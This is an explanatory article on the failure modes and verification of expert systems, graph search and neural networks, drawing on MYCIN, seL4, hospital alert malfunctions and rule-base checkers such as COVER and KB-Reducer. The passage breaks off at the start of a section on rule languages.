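# Expert systems, graph search and neural networks: how they fail and how far they can be verified

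## Three ways a program can decide, and what verification means

Expert systems, graph search programs and neural networks all turn information about a situation into a decision. An expert system applies if-then rules that people have written down. A graph search program finds a path from a starting state to a goal in a model made up of states and the moves between them. A neural network computes its answer using a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to example data. Insurers and tax offices use rule-based programs, satellite navigation relies on graph search, and neural networks pick out people and vehicles in the camera images of self-driving cars.

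Expert systems, graph search and neural networks all produce wrong answers at times. Engineers who want to use one in an aircraft, a hospital or a car have to find out beforehand how it goes wrong and how much they can prove about it. The three differ on both points, largely because each stores its knowledge in a different form.

### One delivery, three programs

Suppose a depot has to send a van across town to a customer, and wants a program to choose the route.

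To build an expert system, the depot asks its most experienced dispatcher to put what she knows into rules. One rule is that if a van is taller than 3 metres, it must not use Mill Lane, because of the bridge. Another is that if it is a weekday between eight and nine, the van must avoid the ring road. A programmer types the rules into a rule base, and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies them to the facts of today's delivery. The dispatcher's knowledge is written out in the rules, so anyone at the depot can read a rule and object to it, but it is much harder to predict what three hundred rules will do together.

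A search program needs a map instead of advice. Each junction is a state, each stretch of road is a move, and each move has a cost in minutes. If the ring road takes 4 + 9 + 5 = 18 minutes and the way through the centre takes 6 + 5 + 8 = 19, the program adds up the costs and returns the ring road. Algorithms such as A* can find the quickest route without trying every path. The program's knowledge consists of the map, which a map company supplied, and the objective (least total minutes), which the depot chose. A person can read both and retrace why the program chose the ring road, although nobody wrote down "take the ring road".

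To build a neural network, the depot collects records of 50,000 past deliveries, each with the address, the hour, the weather and the route the driver took. Engineers then run a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights until its output resembles the drivers' choices. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes training as the algorithmic modification of millions or billions of numbers to minimise a "loss function", a measure of the errors on the training data. The engineers chose the data and the loss function, but nobody chose the individual weights. Even with a printout of the weights, nobody can tell whether the network would route a tall van down Mill Lane.

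### Four places where a fault can lie

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. It is a failure when the program gives the driver of a tall van a route under the Mill Lane bridge. The wrong bridge height in the program's memory is the error, and the mistake that put it there is the fault.

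A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system produces a wrong or harmful result, with its own cause and signs. One program can have many. A van's route planner can fail in timing, by returning a route after the van has left, or in content, by returning a route under a bridge that is too low. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that the system signals from failures that it does not. If the screen shows "no route found", the driver gets out a paper map, but if it shows a plausible wrong route, she follows it to the bridge.

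A bad route can result from a fault in the specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, a depot might ask for the fastest route but forget to include the height of the van.

The knowledge can also be wrong. A rule might give the bridge a clearance of 3.6 metres when the true figure is 3.0, the map might lack a street closure from last week, or the past deliveries might all date from before the depot bought tall vans.

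The algorithm, meaning the method rather than the program text that implements it, may not do what its users assume. A search that stops at the first path it finds will sometimes return a 19-minute route when an 18-minute one exists, and improving the map won't fix this. In a neural network, the algorithm and the knowledge are harder to separate because the training algorithm produces the weights.

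Last, the code may not match the algorithm. For example, a programmer may type "less than" instead of "greater than", or a number may become too large for the memory set aside for it.

A proof usually covers the algorithm or the code. One proof can show that a search method returns the lowest-cost path on every finite map without negative costs, and a separate, much longer proof can show that a particular piece of code carries out that method. Both show correctness only relative to the specification, and both take the map as given. Proofs can also cover rules and weights. A tool may establish that no two rules contradict each other, or that a network's output stays within some limit for a range of inputs, but neither result shows that the rules or weights match the actual streets.

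Often nobody writes a separate specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that in an expert system the facts and rules serve as an implicit specification. In a program that optimises, the objective function is a partial specification, since it requires only that the result be optimal by that measure. In machine learning, the choice of data and training objective defines the specification by example. This complicates verification because, if the rule base is the specification, comparing the program with its rules can never show that a rule is mistaken.

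### Verification, validation and proof

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means finding out whether the specification and the system suit the real task. In 1984 Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", a distinction repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as showing that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation testing as using the product under realistic conditions to see whether typical users can do their work with it. The depot would verify its search program by checking that the routes meet the requirement of least driving time on the map. It would validate the program by letting drivers use it for a month and collecting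 their complaints.

Verification comes in several strengths. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. A map of 400 junctions has 400 × 399 = 159,600 pairs of start and goal, so a test of 1,000 pairs covers about 0.6 per cent of them. Exhaustive checking means running all 159,600, which a computer can do for this map. It is infeasible for a program that takes images as input, because even a 28 by 28 pixel grey image with 256 shades per pixel has about $10^{1888}$ possible versions. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that covers every input in a stated set, often with a machine checking each step. The set can include all possible maps.

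A proof of this kind needs a formal specification, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". For the route, let $w(P)$ be the total cost of a path $P$. Given a start $s$ and a goal $t$, the program must return a path $P$ from $s$ to $t$ on the map such that $w(P) \le w(P')$ for every other path $P'$ from $s$ to $t$. If no path exists, it must report that.

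In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) give a general form for the specification of a function $F$, consisting of a condition on the input, $pre$, and a condition on the input and output together, $post$. The function meets the specification if, for every input $I$ that satisfies $pre$, the pair $(I, F(I))$ satisfies $post$. The specification is complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input, and partial if it leaves some choice. By this standard, the route specification is partial wherever two routes tie for fastest, which is harmless because either route suits the depot equally well.

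### How a verified system can still be wrong

One of the most thorough formal proofs about working software concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs may do. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) produced a machine-checked proof that the kernel's code in the programming language C always follows its abstract specification, assuming that the hardware, the short passages of assembly code and the compiler (the tool that translates C into machine instructions) were correct. Later work on some processors extended the proof to the machine instructions themselves, so it no longer relied on the compiler being correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still assume that about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware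 works as its makers describe.

An error in the proof itself is unlikely, according to seL4's developers, because a small separate tool can recheck it. They advise anyone who is worried to look at the assumptions, and they warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". With the proof, people have a short list of things to examine by other means, instead of having to trust many thousands of lines of code.

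The same can happen on a small scale at the depot. Its search program could come with a correct proof that it always returns the fastest route the map allows for a van of the stated height. If the map wrongly gives the Mill Lane bridge a clearance of 3.6 metres, the proof still holds but the van gets stuck. If the depot never stated the van's height, the problem is what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault, in which the service complies with the specification but users cannot accept it. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it counts as a failure.

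Separate proofs of the parts can also miss failures caused by how the parts interact. In 2017 security researchers published an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Both of its core components had security proofs, but no proof covered the two together. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that complex systems often fail this way, through unforeseen interactions among components that each meet their requirements. They add that the requirements may themselves be faulty. Their examples include the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 crashes that involved the MCAS flight-control software, though they acknowledge that some of their cases began with a faulty component.

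### Tasks without a complete specification

The fastest route has a formal specification because somebody has already turned the streets into junctions and numbers. Recognising a pedestrian is much harder to specify, because the program starts from a grid of pixels. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) begins with Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot". That definition excludes a woman in a wheelchair, although a car must stop for her too. The white paper proposes "person" instead, which is closer to the intention but still leaves open which arrangements of pixels show a person, when that person may be half hidden behind a parked van or wearing a carnival costume. *CAMUS* (2019) likewise objects that there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like, let alone one that allows for weather, light and camera angle.

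Salay and Czarnecki show how far a partial specification of "pedestrian" can go. A sufficient condition identifies things that are certainly pedestrians, such as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, but it misses wheelchair users. A necessary condition rules out things that cannot be pedestrians, such as anything eight feet tall or more, but it does not exclude dogs, bins or postboxes. Many objects meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and the specification does not determine whether they are pedestrians. The sufficient condition also has what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem, because it relies on "leg", "arm" and "head", and nobody has a complete definition of those in pixels either.

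*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the training data as an implicit specification, though not a mathematically precise one, and Kroll and Berzins take a similar view. Salay and Czarnecki reject the data as an adequate substitute for the missing definition, and they have the better case where verification is concerned. A specification is useful because it defines what must happen on inputs that nobody has collected, while a data set covers only its own examples, which may not represent the rest. Training does not amount to verification either, because it fits the network to the same examples that would serve as the test.

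Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, would still apply to a program that had no specification or that people could not read. They gave more weight to the methods the standard recommends more strongly. For a readable program without a specification, 50 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods still applied. For an unreadable program with a specification, 97 per cent of the testing methods still applied, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods did, as many of them require a person to inspect the code. Salay and Czarnecki relied on their own judgement of which methods apply, and the figures count techniques in one standard, so they do not measure how safe any car is. Lacking a specification and being unreadable are separate problems that are easy to confuse,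 and a neural network that recognises pedestrians has both.

Engineers can work around the gap by verifying a partial specification, such as the requirement that the program must still recognize a pedestrian when the whole picture shifts one pixel to the right. They can also replace the original requirement with a stricter and simpler one. Salay and Czarnecki think that if the car must avoid every solid object, an ordinary program with a complete specification may be able to do the safety-critical part, though the car would brake for some things that a human driver would ignore.

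Another approach is to state the requirement for the whole system instead of for perception alone. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, takes this approach because it considers a formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". For a car, the requirement could be a minimum distance from other road users, which is easy to write down. *CAMUS* includes the simulator in the verification problem alongside the network. The simulator draws each scene from a description, so the position of every pedestrian is known before the network processes the image. These guarantees hold for simulated streets, and someone still has to validate the simulator against real ones.

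## How expert systems work and how they fail

The inference engine chooses and applies the depot's rules, so how they behave together depends on it. Developers often use a ready-made engine from a software package called a shell. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, observe that developers then assume the shell's makers have verified the engine, although specifications of what an engine does are rare.

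### The inference cycle

Suppose the depot's rule base contains four rules, in this order:

1. If the van is taller than 3 metres, Mill Lane is closed to it.
2. If it is a weekday between eight and nine, the ring road is slow.
3. If Mill Lane is closed and the ring road is slow, send the van through the centre.
4. If the load is chilled, send the van by the ring road.

At 8.20 on a Tuesday the depot has to deliver chilled food in a van 3.2 metres tall. The engine compares the conditions of every rule with these facts. Rules 1, 2 and 4 match. Rule 3 does not, because the facts do not yet include that Mill Lane is closed or that the ring road is slow. The engine must pick one of the matching rules, a step called conflict resolution, and this engine takes whichever comes first in the list. It applies rule 1, adds "Mill Lane is closed" to the facts and starts again, skipping rules it has already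 used. On the second turn it applies rule 2. On the third, rules 3 and 4 both match. Rule 3 comes first, so the engine routes the van through the centre and stops because it has a route.

If the programmer had typed rule 4 at the top of the list, the engine would have applied it on the first turn and sent the van by the ring road in the rush hour, even though the rules and facts were the same. Other engines prefer the matching rule with the most conditions, or the one that uses the newest fact, so moving a rule base to a different engine can also change its answers. Some programmers rely on the order in which an engine applies rules. Preece notes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that languages in the style of OPS5 became popular partly because they let people write rules almost like the steps of a procedure. In such a program, the effect of a rule depends on when the engine reaches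 it, so a person can't work out that effect by reading the rule alone.

Working from the facts towards a conclusion is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion. To test whether the van should go through the centre, the engine takes rule 3, uses rules 1 and 2 to establish its two conditions, and asks the dispatcher for the van's height if nobody has entered it. It does not ask about the load, which does not affect this conclusion. Backward chaining suits diagnosis, where a doctor could ask about hundreds of things but only a few matter to the illness under consideration. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, used backward chaining. It tried all the rules that bore on a question and combined their support, rather than stopping at the first rule that gave an answer.

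### Certainty factors

Doctors often have to treat an infection before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN's rules needed a way to express partial support. Shortliffe (1976), in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations*, presented the method, which attaches a number called a certainty factor to each conclusion. A factor of 1 means certainty, 0 means no support either way, and negative numbers down to −1 count against the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors $x$ and $y$, the engine combines them as

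$$x + y(1 - x).$$

The second rule closes a fraction $y$ of the gap left between the first rule's value and 1. Two rules of 0.6 give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, and a third rule of 0.6 raises the total to 0.936. The order of the rules does not affect the result, which never exceeds 1.

The formula makes sense when the rules rest on independent evidence. If each piece of evidence has a 0.6 chance of settling the matter, the chance that two independent pieces both fail to settle it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which leaves 0.84. But suppose one depot rule concludes with certainty 0.6 that the ring road is jammed when the radio reports a jam, and another concludes the same with certainty 0.6 when a traffic app shows the road in red. If the radio station takes its reports from the app, the depot has only one observation and the certainty should stay at 0.6. The engine still computes 0.84, because the formula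 has no term for the source of the evidence. If a further rule diverts vans whenever the certainty passes 0.8, a single faulty road sensor feeding the app can divert them all.

Each jam rule is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will approve both. The author can avoid the error by writing a single rule for the shared observation, but must first notice that the two rules share it, and they may come from different experts several years apart.

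### MYCIN against the specialists

The results of a first trial of MYCIN, on blood infections, were hard to interpret because the evaluators knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a program.

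The evaluators found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent, the treating doctors 57.5 and the student 30. MYCIN covered every treatable organism, whereas two of the five specialists each failed to do so once. In the three cases where a majority of the evaluators did not accept MYCIN's prescription, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of them preferred two drugs.

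MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, which supports the claim that the program prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it was better. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation. A more important limitation for safety is that all ten patients had meningitis and a physician had already summarised their records, so the test could not show what MYCIN would do with a patient who had something else.

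### Gaps, contradictions and side effects

An expert system gives no answer when no rule fits the case. Suppose the depot has two rules for choosing a vehicle: if the parcel is fragile, use the small van, and if it is heavy and not fragile, do not use the small van. Preece gives a pair of rules with this structure. A parcel that is neither fragile nor heavy matches neither rule. Two yes-or-no conditions allow only four kinds of parcel, so the gap is easy to spot, but twenty conditions allow over a million. When no rule fits, the dispatcher at least sees an empty screen and can choose a van herself.

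Other gaps produce no warning. Many rule systems treat any fact that nobody has entered as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. If a clerk forgets to type in the van's height, rule 1 does not apply, Mill Lane counts as open, and the next rule may send a tall van down it.

Rules can also contradict each other. In another of Preece's examples, one rule classes teaching assistants as staff and another classes enrolled teaching assistants as students, though the university holds that nobody can be both. An engine that lists every conclusion will show the contradiction, but with one that stops at the first answer, like the depot's, the user never learns that another rule would have given the opposite advice. Checking tools can find many of these gaps and contradictions before anyone uses the system.

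New rules can introduce such faults into a rule base that was working. When the depot added rule 4 at the end of the list, tall vans still went through the centre in the rush hour, so a test would have found nothing wrong. Someone may later move rule 4 to the top to fix a problem with ice cream, and tall vans with chilled loads will then take the ring road in the rush hour. The person who moves the rule has no particular reason to retest tall vans.

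### Cases outside the domain

Douglas Lenat, the computer scientist who started the Cyc project in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge for computers, argued that expert systems are brittle. They can perform at an expert's level inside a narrow field and fail completely just outside it. One of his illustrations was a program for diagnosing skin diseases that, given a description of his rusty car, concluded that the car had measles. A person outside her area of expertise still has common sense and usually realises that she lacks the relevant knowledge. The program had only rules about skin, and the car's spots matched their conditions, so it returned a diagnosis in the same format as a correct one.

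This failure is more dangerous than no answer, because the user gets a definite one and is poorly placed to spot the problem. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the usual arrangement, in which engineers help experts build a system that other people later use to get advice. The expert knows roughly where the rules stop applying but isn't there when someone enters a case.

Developers can add rules that check whether a case belongs to the field, such as whether the patient is human, but these rules cover only the odd cases the developers think of. Lenat's remedy was to supply the missing common sense by hand, in very large amounts. He was right about the cause, but his remedy takes a lot of work, because general knowledge stored as rules needs upkeep like any other rules.

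### Rules that stop working

XCON, an expert system that configured VAX computers for their manufacturer, Digital Equipment, relied on rules about parts. Digital kept bringing out new parts, so the rule base was never finished. O'Keefe and O'Leary add that expert systems usually start as a prototype and grow as people come to understand the decisions better, which makes it hard to say when to validate one. A test result applies only to the version that was tested.

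Hospital software logs how often each rule fires, which provides detailed evidence of what happens next. Electronic health records contain if-then rules that prompt a doctor to order a test or warn against a drug. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One rule suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can upset the thyroid, for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered the alert, while new patients would not have triggered it in their first year even with a working rule, so the number of alerts fell slowly. Nobody noticed until February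 2013, when the alert failed to appear while one of the investigators was demonstrating the software.

Another rule, which reminded doctors to order a lead test for two-year-olds, stopped firing for 850 days. Someone had, apparently by accident, added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count. The software evaluated these incomplete conditions as false, so the rule could never apply.

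Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a linear model to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for growth over time and fewer alerts at weekends. They estimated that 9,774 alerts were missing for amiodarone and 176,708 for lead. Far fewer patients were affected, because one alert can fire several times in a visit. The researchers did not estimate how many patients were harmed.

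The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. In one, an upgrade meant only to clean up the reminder-processing code caused about 859,000 extra alerts, including a suggestion to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. Nobody had changed the rules. In the other, after a server restart, a separate drug classification service began reporting that no drugs belonged to the antiplatelet classes, which include aspirin. The alert system then prompted doctors to prescribe such drugs to heart patients already taking them. Users complained about both problems almost immediately.

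Doctors can report an absurd alert, but they have nothing to report when an alert fails to appear. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of hospital software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and nine from ongoing testing. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, so the survey can't reliably show how common malfunctions are in hospitals generally. It probably undercounts missing alerts in particular, because most respondents relied on users' complaints.

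Later studies suggest that the Boston hospital was not unusual. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. Zhao, Wang and Afra (2025), in *A two-phase framework leveraging user feedback and systemic validation*, followed a commercial system in 14 Canadian hospitals for two years and put the general malfunction rate below 2 per cent, with more malfunctions around upgrades. Even at that rate, nearly every hospital could have some malfunction, because each one runs so many rules and alerts. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* describes a randomised trial of a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The investigators found eight malfunctions in that alert, mostly due to mistakes in conceiving or building it.

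A rule can also fail without anyone editing it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that prompted doctors to offer treatment to smokers who were not yet on a drug to help them quit. The rule identified these drugs by ingredient, including varenicline. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. Once the drug database included the spray, the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the investigators found the fault because he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray. By contrast, when a rule called for blood monitoring in patients who were using only cyclosporine eye drops, doctors typed their objections into the alert's comment box.

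Sometimes the medical practice around the rule changes instead. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. In April 2023, staff suddenly began dismissing one of them, a warning about patients without the right infection precautions, far more often. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time, and interviews suggested that the new policy was one of the causes. The interviews covered only this alert, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The same study found that 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals, and that staff dismissed those 11 about 95 per cent of the time. A nurse who has dismissed nineteen useless warnings may well dismiss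 a twentieth that matters, so alerts that appear too often can also lead to silent failures.

### What an explanation trace can show

An expert system can list the rules it applied and the facts that triggered them. For the tall van, the trace would show that rule 3 chose the route through the centre because Mill Lane is closed (rule 1, height 3.2 metres) and the ring road is slow (rule 2, Tuesday 8.20). If the van is really 2.2 metres tall, the dispatcher will spot the typing error in seconds. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, argued that experts and people seeking advice are more likely to accept a program that can explain itself.

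Users' acceptance of a system can do harm if its rules are wrong. A trace accurately records which rules fired but gives no evidence that they should have. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* attributes this problem to the rules themselves, which link findings to diagnoses but leave out the understanding of disease that justifies the link. For example, a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight need not mention that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor treating a child with a life-threatening infection needs that reason to judge whether to break the rule, and no trace can supply it if nobody wrote it down. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a polished interface can lead users to trust a badly validated system more than they should, and a neat explanation can have the same effect.

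Traces also help least with the hospital failures that were hardest to find, because an alert that never fires leaves no trace on the doctor's screen. A program can show why a rule did not apply, but only if somebody already suspects that rule. The investigators in Boston noticed the problem with the lead-test rule by graphing how often each of 201 alerts had fired over five years. The hospital's log of rule changes had no entry for the rule since 2006, and an automatic audit log was faulty, so they had to restore old backup tapes to find the two stray conditions.

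## How a rule base is checked

The lead-test rule in Boston stopped firing because somebody had added two conditions that could never be true. A program can find such faults by analysing the rules, without testing them on patient cases. Several groups wrote programs to do this in the 1980s. Most of these programs searched for the same few patterns, but under different names and with loose definitions.

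Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, gave the patterns common definitions. They call them anomalies and distinguish four:

- A rule is redundant if removing it would leave the final conclusions unchanged for every permissible input.
- A rule base is ambivalent if some permissible input leads to conclusions that cannot hold together. Most people call this a conflict.
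- A rule base is circular if some of its rules can feed one another in an endless loop.
- A rule base is deficient, or has a gap, if some permissible input leads to no final conclusion.

A permissible input is a combination of facts that could occur in reality. A program cannot work out which combinations are possible, so experts have to declare the impossible ones, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant. They also have to declare which conclusions are incompatible, unless one is the negation of the other.

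### Three rules for a boiler

Suppose a factory has three rules for when the pressure in a boiler is too high. A relief valve can let steam out, and a sensor reports whether the valve has a fault.

- R1: if the valve has no fault, open it.
- R2: if an operator is present, do not open it.
- R3: if the valve has no fault and it is the night shift, open it.

The valve either has a fault or not, and an operator is either there or not, which makes four cases.

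| Valve fault | Operator present | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | R1 (and R3 at night) | Open |
| No | Yes | R1 and R2 (and R3 at night) | Conflict |
| Yes | Yes | R2 | Do not open |
| Yes | No | None | Gap |

R3 is redundant because R1 already opens the valve whenever R3 would. The rules are not circular, but they would be if the factory added "if the pressure reading is reliable, the gauge is sound" and "if the gauge is sound, the pressure reading is reliable". A backward-chaining engine trying to establish either fact would then go back and forth between the two rules, unless it could detect the loop or ask somebody.

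Preece and colleagues stress that an anomaly is a symptom of a probable error and may not be an error itself. For example, a second engineer may have written R3 without noticing R1, in which case deleting R3 would do no harm. But the author of R1 may have meant it to apply only by day and forgotten to type that condition. In that case R1 is the faulty rule, and an engineer who deletes R3 removes the correct rule and keeps the wrong one.

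Some redundancy is deliberate. A rule author may add a rule that reaches a conclusion directly to save running time, or may put a specific rule above a general one, with the general one as a fallback. Preece and colleagues want a tool to warn about these cases anyway, because the fallback works only if the engine tries the rules in the expected order. In a system with certainty factors, like MYCIN, even an exact duplicate is harmful because the engine counts the same evidence twice.

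The gap may also be harmless, but the conflict is harder to justify. If the factory never leaves a faulty valve unattended, an expert can declare that case impossible, and the checker will ignore it.

A person can fill in a table of four cases by hand. With 30 yes-or-no facts there are $2^{30}$ cases, or about a billion, and a computer that checks a million a second needs 18 minutes. With 50 facts it needs nearly 36 years. Comparing rules in pairs takes far less work, since 500 rules make only 124,750 pairs, but it misses faults that involve three or more rules. Checking tools have largely been attempts to catch those faults without listing every case.

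### From ONCOCIN to COVER

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on treating patients in trials of experimental therapies. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) describes a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, who wrote the paper, wanted a check that could run early, because the builders of a new expert system often cannot try even simple cases until they have entered all the rules.

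The program sorts the rules into groups that set the same quantity in the same context, for example the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group, it lists the conditions that the rules mention, builds a table of every combination of their values, and marks which rules apply to each combination. This exhaustive check is practical because the groups are small.

In one worked example, seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan. They use three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. Four of the eight possible combinations had a problem. Two rules duplicated each other in one combination, and two combinations had no rule. In another, two rules gave different doses to a patient with poor blood counts, and only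 one of them reduced the dose because of those counts.

The program then wrote out each missing rule in English, with the dose left blank, for an expert to complete or reject. Suwa and colleagues left that judgement to the expert because, of the inconsistencies they looked for, they considered only conflicts certain to be errors. One rule in the example overlapped with others but was not treated as a problem, because it was marked as a default for use only when every ordinary rule failed.

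Rules cannot always be divided into small groups. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases of their own, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90 per cent of the rules set the same quantity. Sorting the rules by quantity would put most of them in one large table.

Lockheed's CHECK program, described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987), compared rules in pairs and also searched for circular chains. According to Preece and colleagues, it reported a conflict only between rules with the same conditions and opposite conclusions. R1 and R2 have different conditions, so CHECK would have reported no conflict in the boiler rules.

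KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, was a considerable advance because it follows chains of rules. It works out the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. Suppose the factory adds R4: if the valve has a fault, an operator is present (because the alarm has summoned one). "Open" then follows from "no fault", while "do not open" follows either directly from "operator present" or from "fault" through R4 and R2. KB-Reducer reports a conflict between "no fault" and "operator present" because they can occur together, but ignores the pair "no fault" and "fault" because they cannot.

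KB-Reducer did not search for gaps, but COVER, built by Preece's group in Montreal, uses similar sets to find them. With R4 in place the boiler rules have no gap, since a faulty valve now always leads to "do not open". ONCOCIN's checker would still report one, because its table treats the operator's presence as an independent input, even though a rule derives it from the fault.

COVER also avoids listing every combination of inputs. It combines only inputs that existing rules relate to each other, starting with the smallest combinations. When it finds that no rule covers a small combination, it skips the larger ones that contain it. For a rule base with 162 rules and 16 inputs with six possible values each, COVER generated about 168,000 of the $6^{16}$, or about 2.8 trillion, possible combinations.

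COVER may overlook a gap if the rules' author never related the inputs in question. Preece and colleagues acknowledge this, although they also write that these shortcuts never lose a missing case. The boiler example suggests that the acknowledgement is right. None of the original three rules mentions both the valve fault and the operator, so COVER would not build the case of a faulty valve with nobody there. It would report "fault" and "no operator" separately, as inputs that no rule uses, and the engineer would have to realise that the danger arises when they coincide.

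### Faults in real rule bases

COVER runs its checks in stages, starting with those that take the least computation. These find problems such as a rule whose conclusion no other rule uses, often because of a spelling mistake, or an input value that no rule mentions. COVER then compares pairs of rules, and finally searches through chains of rules, which could take several hours on the computers of the time. This order also makes the reports easier to read, because a bad pair of rules can be fixed before it produces a separate alarm in every chain that passes through it.

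Preece reports that COVER found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, the manufacturer 3M and the British health services, and that the checks requiring the least effort found the largest share. Any developer can therefore get much of the benefit with little effort. The comparison includes only faults that COVER can detect, so we can't conclude from it that most faults in rule bases are typing errors.

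In the worst case, the number of input sets KB-Reducer generates triples with each added input, but the tool did better in practice. Checking a base of 570 rules took ten hours and generated about 35,000 sets. Boeing later ran a version on seven of its own systems, found a variety of faults and never met the worst case, though the developers still found that the tool needed a great deal of computation.

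Rushby and Crow (1990) give the most detailed account of one rule base in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*. They examined a prototype meant to diagnose faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with gas thrusters that let astronauts fly outside the Space Shuttle. The prototype had 104 rules in a language called CLIPS. They studied the code, tested it and listed 11 problems.

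Some of the errors were clerical. Four rules required the automatic attitude hold to be off where all the similar rules required it to be on, one rule recorded "thruster" instead of "thrusters", and the program stored four facts that no rule ever used. Other errors were serious. If no command came from the hand controls or the gyroscope, the program looped forever. If more than one command came at once, it reported that the unit was working correctly without having tested anything.

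Rearranging the program's rules in certain ways also made it fail completely. Its programmers had assumed that CLIPS would try earlier rules before later ones of equal priority. The version they used did so, but its documentation warned against relying on this. None of the four anomalies covers this problem, because their definitions treat rules as logical statements, whose order makes no difference. Rushby and Crow call the belief that people can understand such rules without knowing how the engine runs them "a dangerous, but widespread, delusion". They suggested a test mode for CLIPS that would shuffle rules of equal priority.

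The eleven problems found in 104 rules don't indicate the fault rate of expert systems in service. The prototype was a demonstration that nobody had tested exhaustively, and Rushby and Crow say that it was not AI software in any meaningful sense. It carried out a fixed procedure, which they rewrote in 100 lines of BASIC, compared with 1,500 lines in the CLIPS version. The prototype's dependence on order is probably more typical, since Preece found that few realistic rule bases are free of procedural parts. Those parts interfere with the logical reading of the rules, which he gives as the main reason why many anomalies turn out not to be faults.

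### How the rule language affects the cost

A rule base is easy to check for incompatible conclusions when its rules use only facts that are present, as in "if A and B, then C", and any combination of facts may occur. Adding a fact to such a rule base never withdraws a conclusion, so an engineer can run the engine once with every fact switched on. Any incompatible conclusions that can appear together will appear in that run.

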